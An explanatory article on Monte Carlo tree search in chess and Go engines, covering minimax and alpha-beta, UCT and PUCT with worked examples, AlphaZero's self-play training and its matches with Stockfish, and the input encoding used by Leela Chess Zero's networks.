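# Monte Carlo tree search in Leela Chess Zero and similar game engines, and how far its position evaluations can be trusted

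## Chess positions, game trees and evaluation scores

A program using Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move in a game by growing a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, spending most of its effort on the moves that have scored well so far. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program that volunteers build and train, combines this search with a neural network, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did before it and the Go program KataGo also does. Such programs, called engines, output a move and a score for the position. Players use these scores to prepare openings, and websites use them to mark human moves as blunders. The scores are hard to check because for nearly every chess position nobody knows the right answer.

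### Positions, the game tree and the true value

A chess position includes more than the arrangement of the pieces. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) also lists whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (this decides who may still castle), the last move (this decides whether an en passant capture is legal) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because fifty moves without either allow a draw. Shannon ignored the rule that a threefold repetition is a draw. Strictly, that rule makes the earlier moves part of the position as well. Two positions with the same arrangement of pieces can therefore have different correct results.

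A game tree contains every possible way a game can continue from a given position. That position is the root of the tree. Each branch is a legal move by one player, called a half-move or ply, and leads to a new position. The positions where the game ends are the leaves.

The drawing rules keep games from going on forever, so the tree is finite, and in principle one can work backward from the final positions to the root. So in every position, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Ernst Zermelo proved a result of this kind for chess in 1913. A position's true value is its result under best play by both sides, usually written as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

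A position's true value does not show how hard the result is to achieve. A win that takes hundreds of perfect moves counts the same as mate in one, provided the rules allow it. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the free chess site Lichess, describes a seven-piece position in which Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. This position is a win for White without the fifty-move rule but a draw with it.

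Zermelo's result guarantees that a true value exists but gives no practical way to find it. Shannon counted about 30 legal moves in a typical position and about 40 moves by each side in a typical game, which gives about 10¹²⁰ lines of play from the starting position. A machine that worked through one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Many lines lead to the same position, so there are far fewer positions than lines, but still too many to list. Tromp, in *John's Chess Playground*, estimates that there are 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions.

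Exact values are available only for the end of the game, from tablebases. These tables cover every position with a small number of pieces, counting kings and pawns, and are computed backward from checkmate. The seven-piece tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions. Lichess' *Op1* describes an extension to eight pieces, restricted to positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other on the same file. These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. Lichess writes that the full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". Together, the existing tables cover roughly one legal chess position in 10³⁰.

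Chess has not been solved, though some smaller games have. *Othello is Solved* (2023) determined the value of Othello's starting position with a search of about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. Shannon supposed that the starting position in chess is a draw, based on master games, and the belief still rests on that kind of evidence.

We can sometimes prove how the true values of two positions are related without knowing either value or analyzing any lines of play. Shannon showed, for example, that if players were allowed to pass, White could get at least a draw from the starting position. If White has a winning move, White plays it. Otherwise White passes, and Black faces the same position with the colors exchanged, so Black has no winning move either. People who test engines can reason in the same way. If two positions must have equal values and an engine scores them very differently, at least one of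 the scores is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

### Minimax, alpha-beta search and transpositions

Since an engine can't follow the tree to the end of the game, the simplest approach is to stop after a few half-moves, give each position reached there an approximate score, and work backward from those scores. Working backward this way is called minimax. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The scores below are from White's point of view, on a scale from −1 to 1.

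| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | a1 | +0.8 |
| A | a2 | −0.4 |
| B | b1 | +0.1 |
| B | b2 | +0.2 |

Black picks the reply that is worst for White. After A that is a2, so A is worth −0.4. After B it is b1, so B is worth +0.1. White therefore plays B, and the root gets the score +0.1. The +0.8 does not affect the result, because Black would never allow it. Averaging the replies would have favored A instead (+0.2 against +0.15 for B), so a method that uses averages, such as Monte Carlo tree search, must give good replies more weight than bad ones.

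Alpha-beta search, the method of Stockfish and most other traditional engines, gets the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose the engine examines B first and scores it +0.1, then starts on A with the reply a2. That reply already holds White to −0.4, so A can't beat B whatever a1 is worth, and the engine drops A (a cutoff) after three leaves instead of four. Had it begun with A, it would have needed all four, so move order matters a great deal. With w moves in every position and a depth of d half-moves, the full tree has w^d leaves. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed that perfect ordering cuts this to w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets round the half-depth up and down. That gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 leaves in the small example, and about 1.6 million instead of 656 billion with 30 moves and a depth of eight. Real programs order their moves well. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*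 (1994), Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues measured one program each for chess, checkers and Othello, and found that in the deeply searched parts of the tree the first move tried was enough for a cutoff more than 90 to 95% of the time.

Modern Stockfish also skips moves that merely look bad, without proof that they are, so a search to depth 50 doesn't cover every possibility within 50 half-moves. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move on average at that depth, and it can miss some short checkmates that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth.

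Different orders of moves can also lead to the same position. For example, after White moves a pawn to d4 and Black moves a knight to f6, White can move a pawn to c4 and reach the same position as if the two pawn moves had been played in the opposite order. Chess players call this a transposition. Transpositions turn the tree into a network in which one position can have several parents, but the position's true value is the same however the players reached it. Most engines keep a transposition table, a store of positions already searched, to avoid repeating work. Plaat and colleagues calculated that recognizing transpositions made the smallest possible alpha-beta tree four times smaller in chess at depth nine, and nine times smaller in checkers at depth 15. The saving was lower in Othello, where a single move can change many squares and the order of moves matters more. A program that stores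 the same position in two places and searches each separately can end up with two different scores for it.

### What an engine's score means

Shannon suggested calculating the approximate score as a sum. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, each available move adds a tenth, and the evaluation is White's total minus Black's. Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration, but his distinction between exact and approximate evaluations holds for every later engine. An exact evaluation can take only three values, while an approximate one has a more or less continuous range. Shannon thought this range was appropriate because, in practice, being a queen ahead is an easy win and being a pawn ahead may be a very difficult one.

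AlphaZero and Leela, whose engine is called Lc0 for short, score positions on a scale from −1 to 1. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* gives the simplest version, in which the score is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss. If an engine gives the side to move a 50% chance of winning, 40% of drawing and 10% of losing, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) expresses the same information as an expected game score, which counts a draw as half a win and is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 in this example. Adding one to a score on the −1 to 1 scale and dividing by two gives the expected score.

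Under perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so no position has a true value of +0.4. Such a score could be read as uncertainty about a position that is probably either a win or a draw, or as a forecast of the result when players who make mistakes play on from it. Engines mostly learn from the results of actual games, which mixes the two. The forecast also depends on who is playing. Version 0.30.0 of Leela Chess Zero can adjust its win, draw and loss chances to the two players' Elo ratings, so the same position gets different scores for different opponents (Lc0, 2023). This makes it hard to show that a single score is wrong, because +0.4 may be a good forecast even for a position that perfect play would draw.

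Chess software usually shows the score in pawns or centipawns, where 100 centipawns make one pawn. A score of +1.00 originally meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. In version 15.1, released in December 2022, the Stockfish team redefined it as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Almost all the other games at that score are draws, so +1.00 corresponds to about +0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. Leela's developers added an optional display with the same convention in version 0.30.0.

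The value of a centipawn still changes, though. On September 1, 2026, the Stockfish developers recalculated it from about two million recent games, and a score of 78 centipawns became roughly 100. The change affects only the displayed scores, not the engine's play, according to *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) from Next Chess Move (NCM), a site that tests new versions of Stockfish. By the same calculation, a score of 0.00 in a typical middlegame meant a draw 98.7% of the time. Comparing centipawn scores from different years or engines therefore requires checking which convention each score uses.

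The table above gave every score from White's side, but many engines score a position for the player whose turn it is. The sign then flips with every half-move, because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other. In the example, Black is to move after B, and Black's best result there is −0.1, so White's score for playing B is +0.1. The same rule now applies to both players. A position's score is the largest number obtained by negating the score of each position that a legal move can lead to. For true values, this means that if the player to move has only one legal move, or plays a best one, the value after the move is exactly the negative of the value before it.

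### Elo ratings

A score describes a position. For the strength of a player or an engine, chess uses the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by D points, the player's expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The Irish Chess Union sets out this formula in *Basic Rating Formulae*. For D = 100, the power is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.562, and E is 1/1.562, or 0.64. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the same 0.64 for gaps of 99 to 106 points in the table it uses for its own ratings. A score of 64% over 100 games could come from 64 wins and 36 losses, or from 28 wins and 72 draws.

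Engine testers use the formula in reverse to calculate a rating difference from a match score. NCM played 500 games between the Stockfish version of September 1, 2026 and the much older Stockfish 15, and the new version won 223, lost 43 and drew 234. Its score of 68% corresponds to a lead of 131 Elo points, give or take 13. This difference depends on the test conditions. Between strong engines, almost every game from a balanced opening is a draw, which makes the rating differences smaller. According to the Stockfish FAQ, openings with a clear advantage for one side can increase them. Time limits and the choice of opponents also matter, so 100 Elo in one experiment need not equal 100 Elo in another.

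### Neural networks

Shannon wrote an evaluation formula by hand. Today's engines use a neural network, a formula with too many adjustable numbers, called weights, for anyone to choose by hand. Its input is the position written as a list of numbers, for instance a 1 for every square with a white knight on it and a 0 for every square without one. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and repeats this over several layers. The last layer's output is the evaluation. To train the network, a program runs it on an enormous number of positions that each have a target, such as the final result of the game. The program repeatedly measures how far the output is from the target and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

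The training targets can also come from another engine. The Stockfish team trained the network for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. The two engines' evaluations are therefore not independent, even though the engines search in very different ways, and agreement between them is weaker evidence that a score is right than agreement between separately trained engines would be.

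Stockfish's network is small enough to evaluate a position in under a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Leela's networks run best on graphics processors, which handle many positions at once, but they are so much larger that Leela still examines far fewer positions per second and depends more on the quality of each evaluation. Training makes the average error over the training positions small, but does not by itself guarantee that the network gives equal scores to positions that must have equal values, or opposite scores to the positions before and after a forced move.

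## From random playouts to AlphaZero, 2006 to 2018

Monte Carlo tree search began with the game of Go, where programmers had no formula like Shannon's for scoring a position. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19×19 or 9×9, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. All stones are alike, so counting them is little help in judging a position, and a group that looks safe may turn out to be lost many moves later.

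Judging positions was a bigger obstacle for Go programs than the size of the game, as Coulom observed in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* in 2006. On the 9×9 board, Go has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, yet the methods of chess programming had not produced a player stronger than experienced humans. A chess program can stop its search at a quiet position, where no capture is pending, and add up the pieces, but most Go positions are not quiet in that sense. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, says Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it, so programs had to learn from games.

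### Random playouts

Without a formula, a program can still evaluate a position by finishing the game. It plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this from the same position. Each game is called a playout. A single playout gives almost no information, but if Black wins 600 out of 1,000, then random play from this position wins for Black about 60% of the time, give or take three percentage points.

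Random players don't answer threats, so how often they win is an imperfect guide to choosing a move. In the small example with White's moves A and B, plain averaging picked the wrong move. A million more playouts would not correct this, because they would only estimate the same average more precisely.

Coulom's program Crazy Stone, written for the 9×9 board, dealt with this by storing the opening moves of its random playouts as a tree. Whenever a playout passed through a stored position that an earlier playout had visited, the program added the next position to the tree. For every stored position, it kept the number of playouts and the sum of their results. Until a position had 81 visits, one for each point of the board, the program picked moves there at random with the help of a few simple rules. After that, it chose each move roughly according to the probability that the move was better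 than the current best move, so good replies gradually came to make up most of the average.

That probability never fell to zero. Earlier Go programs had permanently discarded moves that scored badly. This is dangerous in a tree because a move may look bad until the search finds the strong follow-up that justifies it.

Crazy Stone won a computer Go tournament ahead of eight other programs, though Coulom thought luck was probably a main factor because there were only six rounds. In matches of 100 games, it scored 61% against Indigo, another Monte Carlo program, and at most 36% against GNU Go, a traditional one. Most of its losses to GNU Go came from long forced sequences that GNU Go found and Crazy Stone missed. Crazy Stone's wins came from evaluating the whole board better.

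### UCB1 and UCT

Coulom had set his rule for sharing out playouts largely by trial and error. In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took a rule from the mathematics of gambling. Suppose a player faces a row of slot machines, each with an unknown average payoff between 0 and 1. Coins put into poor machines are wasted, but the player can only find out which machines are poor by trying them. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem. The regret is the player's total loss compared with always playing the best machine.

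The rule UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") solves the problem by playing the machine with the largest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / s),

where t is the number of plays on all machines together and s the number on this machine. After 100 plays, for example, a machine with 90 plays and an average of 0.7 gets 0.7 + 0.32 = 1.02. A machine with only 10 plays and an average of 0.6 gets 0.6 + 0.96 = 1.56, so the player tries it next. The second term is a margin for bad luck. If the payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the chance that the machine's true average lies above the sum is at most 1/t⁴. For many kinds of payoff, no strategy can keep the regret from growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays, and UCB1 stays within a constant factor of that limit.

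Kocsis and Szepesvári's algorithm UCT ("UCB applied to trees") treats every position in the tree as its own row of slot machines, with one machine for each legal move. In a game program, one iteration has four steps:

1. Starting from the root, the program follows the move with the highest UCB1 score in each position until it reaches one with an untried move (selection).
2. It plays an untried move and adds the new position to the tree (expansion).
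3. It finishes the game from there with a playout (simulation).
4. It adds the result to the totals of every position on the path back to the root, with the sign reversed at every half-move (backup, or backpropagation).

The program repeats this until its time runs out. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's version, it then plays the move with the highest average. AlphaZero and Leela instead play the move with the most visits, which is safer because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck.

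### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The main theorem about UCT covers trees of limited depth. As the number of iterations n grows, the expected error of the score at the root shrinks in proportion to (ln n)/n, and the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero. The proof works from the bottom of the tree upward. The bonus of a neglected move keeps growing, so the program keeps returning to every move, but in any one position it visits each inferior move only about ln n times. The share of inferior moves in the average therefore goes to zero, and the average approaches the score of the best move. Once this is true of the positions on one level, the same reasoning applies to the level above.

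Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, pointed out a gap in the proof. One step assumes a kind of independence between payoffs that doesn't hold in a tree, where each payoff depends on what the program has learned from earlier ones. They proved convergence for a different bonus, proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), which replaces the logarithm with a power of t. More recent theory, such as *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), also uses bonuses of this kind. Shah and colleagues showed that if the scores at the bottom of the tree are wrong by up to ε, the error at the root approaches a fixed fraction of ε, not zero, as visits accumulate. That fraction doesn't carry over to chess, because their setting is a single decision maker for whom later rewards count less. But in chess too, a search of limited depth inherits part of the error of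 its evaluations.

Neither theorem gives a number of visits that is enough in practice, and for some trees that number is impractically large. In one example, a player can stop or continue at each of 20 steps. Stopping at the first step scores 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last, but continuing all 20 times scores 1. The best line looks worse and worse until its end. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) introduced this kind of tree, and *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the original proofs. With UCT, the number of iterations needed to find the score of 1 grows as a tower of exponentials (e to the power of e to the power of e, and so on) whose height increases with the length of the chain. With a bonus of the form t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), which Shah and colleagues proved to converge,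 the growth is still doubly exponential. The two results are compatible because convergence can be proved without limiting the size of the constants. Trying each line of the 20-step game once would take 21 attempts, and even a full tree with two moves at each of 20 steps has only about a million lines.

These are worst cases, and UCT did far better on random trees. Kocsis and Szepesvári generated some trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20, and others with eight moves and a depth of eight. They ran each algorithm 200 times on each of 200 trees. UCT settled on the correct move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta search did, and it could be faster if a small failure rate was acceptable. Plain Monte Carlo, which chose moves uniformly at random, leveled off at a substantial failure rate. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT with a bonus that changed with depth,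 so it was not exactly the algorithm in their theorem.

Real games probably lie between the two. A chess sacrifice that looks bad for ten half-moves and then wins is somewhat like the misleading chain.

### Priors, and a network in place of the playout

A full-size Go board offers up to 361 moves, and UCB1 tries every one before it repeats any. A player with some experience would rule out most of them at a glance. Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, showed how a bandit rule could use such a first impression. A predictor is applied to the position once, before any trials, and gives the moves weights M that sum to 1. Rosin's rule PUCB ("Predictor + UCB") then subtracts a penalty of (2/M)·√(ln t / t) from each move's score, where t is the number of trials. A move with a weight of 0.5 has a penalty 50 times smaller than one with a weight of 0.01, and all penalties shrink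 as trials accumulate.

In the worst case, UCB1's regret grows with the square root of the number of moves. Rosin's bound doesn't depend on the number of moves, but it is proportional to 1/M*, where M* is the weight the predictor gives the best move. This factor is 2 if the best move gets half of the total weight, and 1,000 if it gets a thousandth. A good predictor therefore saves a lot of search, but a bad one can make the search less efficient than it would be with no predictor.

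By 2013 the method had spread well beyond Go. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013) noted that it was used in games without a trustworthy evaluation function, but that Go programs were still far weaker than the best humans. DeepMind closed that gap with neural networks. Its program AlphaGo beat a professional player on the full board in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. One network, trained at first on human games, supplied the prior probability of each move. Another predicted the winner, and AlphaGo averaged that prediction with the result of a playout.

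In 2017, AlphaGo Zero dropped both the human games and the playouts. It used a single network with a policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value head, which predicts the result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) presented AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

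In these programs, the third step of each iteration is one call to the network. The network's value replaces the playout result, and its policy provides the priors for the moves from the new position. If the game is already over at that position, the program uses the actual result instead. Using a network in this way made Monte Carlo tree search competitive in chess for the first time. Chess programs with traditional Monte Carlo search had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs. This is unsurprising, since a player moving at random will often leave a queen where the opponent can take it, and the opponent, also moving at random, will often fail to take it.

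The name "Monte Carlo" has outlived the random games. Silver and colleagues still describe a search as a series of simulated games, though each one now stops at the edge of the tree, and the program still scores a move by averaging the results. But nothing in the basic loop is random anymore. A program that runs the search twice with the same network and the same settings, one iteration at a time, gets the same tree. (AlphaGo Zero kept one random element. It rotated or reflected the board at random before each evaluation, so that the network's different mistakes on the eight versions would average out. AlphaZero left this out, because the rules of chess don't have those symmetries.)

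The switch from random playouts to a neural network affects how far one can trust a score. Part of the error in a score from 1,000 playouts comes from chance. The size of that part is known, and more playouts from the same position reduce it. A network always gives the same number for the same input, so repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce its error. More search can help only by adding evaluations of other positions, and formulas for sampling error can't measure the error that remains.

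### The PUCT formula

AlphaGo and its successors replaced UCB1 with a rule called PUCT. In each position, the program follows the move with the largest value of

Q + c·P·√N_parent / (1 + N).

Q is the average of all evaluations found below the move so far, from the point of view of the player making it. P is the move's prior, N is its visit count, and N_parent is the visit count of the position where the player is choosing. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Rosin subtracted a penalty from unlikely moves, whereas PUCT multiplies the bonus by the prior. Both methods make the program slow to try a move with a low prior.

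Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, each move returns a fixed value at every visit: 0.10 for A, 0.30 for B and −0.20 for C. The constant c is 1.5, and an unvisited move has a provisional Q of 0, the value AlphaZero used according to Lc0. N_parent starts at 1 because the network has already evaluated the position.

| Visit | √N_parent | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
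|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | A |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.26 | B |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.30 | B |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.34 | A |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.37 | B |

At the first visit all three values of Q are 0, so the choice depends only on the priors, and A scores 1.5 × 0.6 × 1 / 1 = 0.90. Before the second visit, A has a Q of 0.10 and one visit, so its score is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 1.41 / 2 = 0.74, which is still the highest. By the third visit, A's bonus has shrunk enough that the program tries B and finds that it is better.

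The search takes much longer to act on this discovery. If the example continues by the same rule, A and B trade visits, and B first has more visits than A after the 22nd. A program that stopped after 21 visits and played the most visited move would not favor B, even though it had found B's true value on the third visit. The initial estimate, which is wrong here, affects the choice until enough visits outweigh it.

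C gets its first visit only on the 14th turn. UCB1 would have tried it within the first three. A fourth move with a prior of 0.001 would have a score of 0.0015 × √N_parent before its first visit, which can't overtake B's 0.30 until N_parent passes 40,000. A search with a smaller budget would never visit that move, even if it were a brilliant sacrifice. The exact numbers differ in Leela because it changes both the exploration constant and the provisional value of unvisited moves.

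No convergence proof covers PUCT as these programs use it. Shah and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero's bonus, which grows as t^(1/2)/s, qualitatively similar to the one in their proof, but the two differ, and their analysis includes no priors. Orseau and Munos extended their lower bound to AlphaZero's rule. For the 20-step chain with equal priors and c = 4, their formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ iterations, about 10⁷⁷, before the search first finds the best line. (The paper's own worked figure is 2²⁰⁴⁸, which is larger than its formula yields.) High priors on the moves along the chain would greatly shorten the search, so in practice its length depends heavily on the policy.

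### Averaging and minimax

After six visits in the example, A and B have three each, so the search scores the position as the average of the six values, (3 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.30)/6 = 0.20. The position is worth 0.30, because the player can choose B, and minimax would return the same value. The search's score is a third too low even though the search has already found B's exact value.

The gap closes as visits concentrate on B. After 100 visits, A has 33, B has 65 and C has 2, and the average is about 0.22. After 10,000 visits, B has about 95% of them and the average is about 0.29.

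This pace arises because the program stops choosing an inferior move when its bonus no longer makes up for the difference g between its value and that of the best move. Setting c·P·√N_parent/(1 + N) equal to g gives roughly c·P·√N_parent/g visits for the inferior move. Each visit lowers the sum of values by g, so together they lower it by about c·P·√N_parent, however bad the move is, because a worse move gets proportionally fewer visits. Adding up the inferior moves and dividing by the number of visits puts the average below the best move's value by about c·(1 − P_best)/√N_parent, where P_best is the prior of the best move. In the example this shortfall is 1.05/√N_parent, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many visits. A policy that gave B a prior of 0.9 from the start would cut the shortfall to a seventh.

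So far B has returned exactly 0.30 at every visit. In a real search, B's value is an average over the opponent's replies. Suppose two visits went to the best reply, which leaves the player with 0.20, and one went to a weaker reply that leaves 0.50. The average is 0.30, which is too high because a good opponent would choose the best reply and hold the player to 0.20. Averaging distorts the player's score at every level of the tree, making it too low where the player chooses and too high where the opponent does. These errors partly offset each other, but nothing makes them cancel exactly. However large the total budget is, positions deep in the tree get only a handful of visits each, so their averages have hardly begun to approach minimax.

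Coulom compared two ways of evaluating a position, the average of all playouts and the maximum over the moves, on 1,500 positions from games played by his program Crazy Stone. He measured the error of each against a mixture of the two methods computed from twice as many playouts. Errors are in points of the final Go score on a 9×9 board, and the typical error is the root mean square.

| Playouts | Average: mean error | Average: typical error | Maximum: mean error | Maximum: typical error |
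|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | 6.44 | +37.00 | 41.70 |
| 4,096 | −1.55 | 2.84 | +3.33 | 4.48 |
| 32,768 | −0.52 | 2.15 | +0.10 | 2.19 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | 1.85 | +0.25 | 1.49 |

With few playouts, the maximum is useless because the highest of dozens of noisy estimates usually belongs to the move with the luckiest playouts, not the best move. The average is too low throughout, as in the PUCT example, but it is far more stable at first. The maximum becomes more accurate than the average somewhere between 32,768 and 65,536 playouts. Coulom compared both with a better estimate from the same program because he had no true values, so the table shows how the two methods behave, not how close either came to the truth.

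Silver and colleagues made a related argument for AlphaZero. A neural network can make large errors on individual positions. Minimax carries the biggest errors up to the root because it selects positions whose scores are mistakenly high, while averaging over many positions lets the errors cancel. They offered this as a possible explanation and didn't test it separately. The errors also cancel only if some scores are too high and others too low. If the network misjudges a lasting feature, such as a blocked pawn structure, most positions in the tree share that feature and probably the same error, so the average keeps it.

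### Training by self-play

AlphaZero's network started with random weights and learned from games the program played against itself. For every move in these games, the program ran a search of 800 iterations. It then picked a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visit count, so that the games would vary.

Each position from a finished game provided two targets. The policy's target was the share of visits that each move had received in the search. The value head's target was the result of the game for the player to move, on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Training adjusted the weights to reduce

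(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + k·‖θ‖²,

where z is the result and v the predicted value, π is a move's share of the visits and p its prior, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term, with a small constant k, keeps the weights θ from growing too large.

The three moves in the earlier example show how the policy improves. The network gave them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but after 100 visits their shares of the visits were 0.33, 0.65 and 0.02. Training on these shares raises the prior of B and lowers the other two, so the next search in a similar position finds B sooner and uses its visits to search deeper. Better searches produce better training targets, and the cycle repeats. The cycle can also stall if the policy gives a good move almost no probability, because the search never visits the move, its share stays at zero, and the network learns to keep its prior near zero.

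To prevent this, the program mixed random noise into the priors at the root of every training search, so that it sometimes explored unlikely moves in more depth. The noise came from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1, with a parameter of 0.3 for chess and 0.03 for Go. A smaller parameter concentrates the noise on fewer moves, which suits Go because it has many more moves to choose from. Because the noise applied only at the root, it did not make the search more likely to explore unlikely moves deeper in the tree. In matches, AlphaZero played the most visited move.

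The value head therefore learned to predict the results of games AlphaZero played against itself, with 800 search iterations per move and some deliberate randomness. Its training target for each position was the final result of the game, even if one side threw away a win 30 moves later.

AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 specialized processors called TPUs. By DeepMind's own measurements, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with both playing at one second per move.

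### The matches against Stockfish

The 2017 preprint reported a 100-game match against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Both programs had one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with a 1-gigabyte transposition table, and AlphaZero ran on a machine with four TPUs.

Chess programmers and players objected to almost all of these conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, said that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, although its developers had worked hard on making it identify the critical moments in a game and spend extra time on them. He added that the transposition table was much too small for so many threads, that few people had tested Stockfish with that many, and that the version was a year old. He expected far more draws under normal conditions.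 The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura compared the hardware mismatch to a Google supercomputer playing against a laptop. Others pointed out that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good opening moves, although its developers had optimized it for play with one.

DeepMind replied a year later with a larger set of matches. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported them in *Science* in December 2018. In *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), its announcement of the paper, DeepMind called the earlier results preliminary. Each side now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, to divide freely among its moves. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading tournament for chess programs, and had endgame tablebases and 32 gigabytes for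 its transposition table. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Elo lead | 100 | 52 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's transposition table | 1 GB | 32 GB |

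AlphaZero's lead had fallen to about half, and the share of draws had risen from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. The matches had 100 and 1,000 games, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in the lead. The objections therefore had some substance, but AlphaZero still won. Several conditions changed at once, so we can't tell from the results which mattered most.

The paper also included further matches that addressed the complaints about the old Stockfish version and the missing opening book. AlphaZero won by a large margin against Stockfish's newest version as of January 13, 2018, and against a variant with a strong opening book. It also won when games started from the opening positions of the 2016 TCEC championship and, in another match, when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

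Whether the hardware was fair remained an open question, and it may have no answer. Stockfish couldn't use TPUs, and AlphaZero's network would have been very slow without them. DeepMind ran each program on the hardware it was designed for. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. Stockfish had also been updated by the time the paper appeared. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, expected AlphaZero to lose to the latest version, Stockfish 10, under TCEC conditions.

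The matches showed that a search based on averaging could compete with the best alpha-beta program in chess. They are much weaker evidence that AlphaZero's scores were accurate, since an engine whose evaluations were all 0.1 too high for White would still choose nearly the same moves. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could not repeat the matches or test the scores on their own positions.

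## Leela Chess Zero: how the engine searches and scores a position, 2018 to 2026

Most of what outsiders know about Monte Carlo tree search in chess comes from Leela Chess Zero, because anyone can download the program and read its code. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced the project in January 2018 and adapted it from Leela Zero, a Go engine by Gian-Carlo Pascutto. Volunteers generate self-play games on their own computers, and by June 2025 they had produced more than 2.5 billion.

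Leela Chess Zero consists of a search engine, Lc0, and a separate file of network weights. Users can pair the engine with many networks and change dozens of settings. Leela's score for a position therefore depends on the engine version, the network, the settings and the number of nodes searched, and nobody can reproduce a published score without knowing all of them.

### What goes into the network

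Leela's networks receive a position as 112 grids of 8×8 numbers, or planes. AlphaZero used 119. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, list the contents:

| Planes | Content |
|---|---|
| 96 | The 12 kinds of piece, in the current position and the seven before it |
| 8 | Whether each of these eight positions is a repetition |
| 4 | The four castling rights |
| 1 | Whether Black is to move |
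| 1 | Half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, divided by 100 |
| 2 | All zeros and all ones, left over from an early design |

The list has no plane for en passant rights, but the network can infer them from the previous position, which shows whether a pawn has just advanced two squares.

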